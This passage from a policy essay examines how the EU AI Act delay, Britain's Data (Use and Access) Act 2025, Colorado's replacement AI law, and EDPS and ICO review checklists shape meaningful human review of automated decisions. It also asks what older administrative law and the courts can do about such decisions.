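The legal scholar Claudio Sarra, whom Popescu Ljungholm cites, points out that the human oversight required by Article 14 can take a decision outside Article 22, so a safeguard in one law can remove the protection of another. The SCHUFA ruling and the guidelines on token gestures reduce this risk. Sarra would go further and ask whether the reviewer's judgment was in substance independent of the software's answer. His test fits the experimental evidence, since reviewers who see the system's verdict first may repeat its mistakes. It would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to study how reviewers behave.

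### Sixteen more months

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The amendment that delayed them appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU separated the amendment from a larger package of digital reforms so that it would pass in time.

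The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons. The technical standards that show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies meant to supervise those companies. These delays made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected.

Europe's data protection authorities accepted part of this. In January the EDPB, the board that brings the national authorities together, issued a joint opinion with the EDPS. They conceded that some of the reasons might be "at least partially objective", as the Romanian authority, ANSPDCP, records. But they were concerned about people's rights and asked legislators to keep the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. The deadline was still movable then, and the law firm Reed Smith reports that the authorities feared this would undermine legal certainty. The fixed dates in the final text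 should largely solve that problem.

Their objection about older systems is more serious. The AI Act exempts many high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly, so postponing the duties exempts more systems. A company that starts using a recruitment tool in November 2027 may never have to meet the requirements, while a competitor that waits until January will. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring their older systems into compliance, but private employers and lenders have no such deadline. This is close to what Collingridge feared, because the systems become established before the rule takes effect and are then exempt from it.

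Agence Europe reports that the Greens and the Left in the European Parliament accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail", while several centrist and right-wing groups wanted more simplification.

The amendment also weakened a duty that already affects reviewers. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, although the authorities had advised keeping the old duty. But the amendment also lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias where strictly necessary, which could help an agency find patterns that no reviewer would see in a single file.

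It is unclear whether the delay affects the right to an explanation. The law firm Steptoe says the delay applies to the first three sections of the act's third chapter. Article 86, which contains the right, is in a later chapter, so its start date seems unchanged. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those postponed.

### Britain loosens an old rule

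Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. An organisation can now let software make significant decisions alone in most circumstances, if it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, and Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they don't apply to earlier decisions.

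Shoosmiths points out that most organisations have lost a reason to pay for human review before decisions are made. Under the old law, putting a competent person in charge of each decision was one way to avoid the ban. Most organisations can now let the software decide and wait for objections.

The change may not be worse for everyone. It could make organisations more honest, and an employer that admits its software rejects candidates has to offer them a human review, while one that pretends a manager decides may offer nothing. But the change leaves Ruth without her rent money while she waits for an answer to her objection.

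Ministers can also make regulations, with parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful human involvement, so they could either rule out or approve a one-second click. The act already uses a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if no human had an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would pass that test if an official could have opened the file but didn't.

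### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that it was due to take effect in February 2026 and that the legislature later delayed it to 30 June. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in court, and LawFuel reports that a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the request of both sides. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which had passed the two chambers 57 to 6 and 34 to 1. The 2024 act will therefore never apply, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

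The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes its main requirements as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the centre of the old act. This is a large loss, because a job applicant can ask for a review of her own rejection but can't see whether the software rejects women twice as often as men. The older duty would have required the employer to check. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but somebody has to find the pattern before challenging it.

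The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it. The state's attorney general must write rules on the new law's disclosure requirements by the same day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, so companies may have little time to read them.

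State laws also face pressure from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then pursued the same goal through an executive order in December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened some states' broadband funding. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. It couldn't repeal the act, which would take Congress, a court or the state itself, but it gave Colorado another reason to back away from the act.

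Blocking state rules without a federal law in place would leave people with less protection than they have now. The order's supporters reasonably object to companies having to follow fifty different laws, but that is an argument for passing a federal law.

Colorado's legislators foresaw the harm well enough to write a law against it, and Britain had a rule in force for decades before relaxing it. The technology didn't develop too quickly for either to regulate, so this isn't quite the problem Collingridge described. Lawmakers in both places decided that the rules were too burdensome, and they can reverse that decision.

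### What regulators now count as a real review

Laws that require "meaningful" review leave regulators to say what the word means. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, is the more practical of two recent attempts. It asks EU institutions whether they:

- set a maximum workload for each reviewer's shift and give no other tasks during it;
- let reviewers halt the entire system if they suspect a general fault, without fear of reprisal;
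- have more than one person independently check decisions with serious effects;
- insert artificial errors to measure how many the reviewers catch, and how fast;
- test how well reviewers decide without the software;
- reconsider the review process whenever the system changes.

Several items on the checklist address failures in earlier cases. The power to halt a system would have helped a Polish job adviser who kept seeing the same mistake. A sensible workload limit would rule out signing fifty refusals in ten seconds, but the checklist doesn't include a number.

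Following the checklist would be expensive for a large system, since having two people check each serious decision doubles the staff. The EDPS also gives 10 percent as an example sampling rate, which makes sense for a system with 2,000 decisions a day. For a million, it would mean checking 100,000 files, far more than an agency needs to find most common faults.

The EDPS says that oversight is no "silver bullet" and that a system that needs frequent correction should be fixed before it goes into use. This answers part of Green's criticism that policymakers use human review to excuse bad systems. But the checklist is for self-assessment, and the EDPS states that it doesn't measure compliance with the law, so an institution could tick only half the boxes and still use the system.

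Under draft ICO guidance in Britain, designing the system doesn't count as meaningful involvement, and neither does typing in the data. In one of the guidance's examples, a manager reviews records from an automatic clocking-in system and then warns an employee about lateness. The guidance accepts her involvement as meaningful. It probably is if she asks why the employee was late, but she adds very little if she only confirms that the clock recorded five late arrivals.

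The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, asks for manageable caseloads, independent reviewers and a log of every override and the reasons for it. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives its reviewers misleading information to see whether they challenge it. If the reviewers find a serious fault, it suggests a fallback such as manual processing. The fallback is the closest any of this guidance comes to Collingridge's advice, but the toolkit lists it only as an option.

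British organisations still have no final guidance defining the key term in the new law. The consultation closed in May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO expected to publish the final text that summer. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the guidance as "forthcoming". A statutory code, which courts would have to take into account, isn't expected before 2027. Organisations have therefore been free to automate since February without settled guidance on the limits of that freedom. An ICO (2026) impact assessment found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

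### What older law can do

The main reply to the argument that the law came too late is that courts don't need a statute on algorithms. Public bodies already have to give reasons, rely on evidence, respect privacy and pay the benefits required by law. Robodebt ended because it broke social security law, and SyRI because it violated the right to private life. The South African judge relied on constitutional rights to equality and social assistance.

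De Bellis provides a broader test by comparing how legal experts on eleven jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, the United States and China, would resolve an invented case. In it, a tax authority uses an algorithm to demand extra tax and a fraud penalty from a person whose income and tax were the same as the year before, and gives no reason.

Most of the experts thought the demand could be annulled, though on different grounds. In Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, the failure to give reasons would be enough. In Germany, the ground would be a lack of evidence. An American court would consider whether the authority had acted arbitrarily, as a New York court did in a case where an algorithm had reassessed property values but owners whose homes had lost value didn't get lower taxes.

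Under an especially useful Estonian rule, an authority may issue an order automatically only if software can verify all the conditions for it. South Africa's bank check would not meet this standard, because the software can't determine that Lerato's R2,400 was for a funeral.

These are opinions about a hypothetical case with an obvious fault, and they assume that the taxpayer goes to court. Real cases are often harder. De Bellis notes that people in France can usually ask how an algorithm weighted their data, but exceptions for investigating offences would keep the source code from someone accused of tax fraud. Judges may also fail to apply existing law. In the childcare benefit cases, Dutch courts failed for years to apply the principle of proportionality.

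### The price of waiting for a court

Even successful cases take a long time. The woman who asked SCHUFA about her score in 2018 waited five years for the ruling. The South African grant checks were still running nearly two years after a judge declared them unlawful. Popescu Ljungholm emphasises that such cases also depend on someone with the knowledge, money and stamina to sue.

Robodebt raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people in 52 months, or some 8,300 a month on average. If a court had ended the scheme two years earlier, about 200,000 people might never have received a demand. Yet the scheme ended quickly once a suitable case reached the Federal Court.

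So the reply refutes the claim that governments have lost control. A court can stop a system that has run for years, and in Australia a court ruling also gave legal force to the cancellation of hundreds of thousands of debts. The reply is much weaker against the claim that the law comes late, because courts usually act only after someone has been harmed and has sued. Older law also does little about bias that nobody outside the agency can see.

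New statutes are most useful when they impose duties before the first decision, such as testing the system, publishing how it works and keeping records that would allow bulk correction. The AI Act's high-risk duties include testing and record-keeping, so postponing them matters more than how any right to complain is worded.
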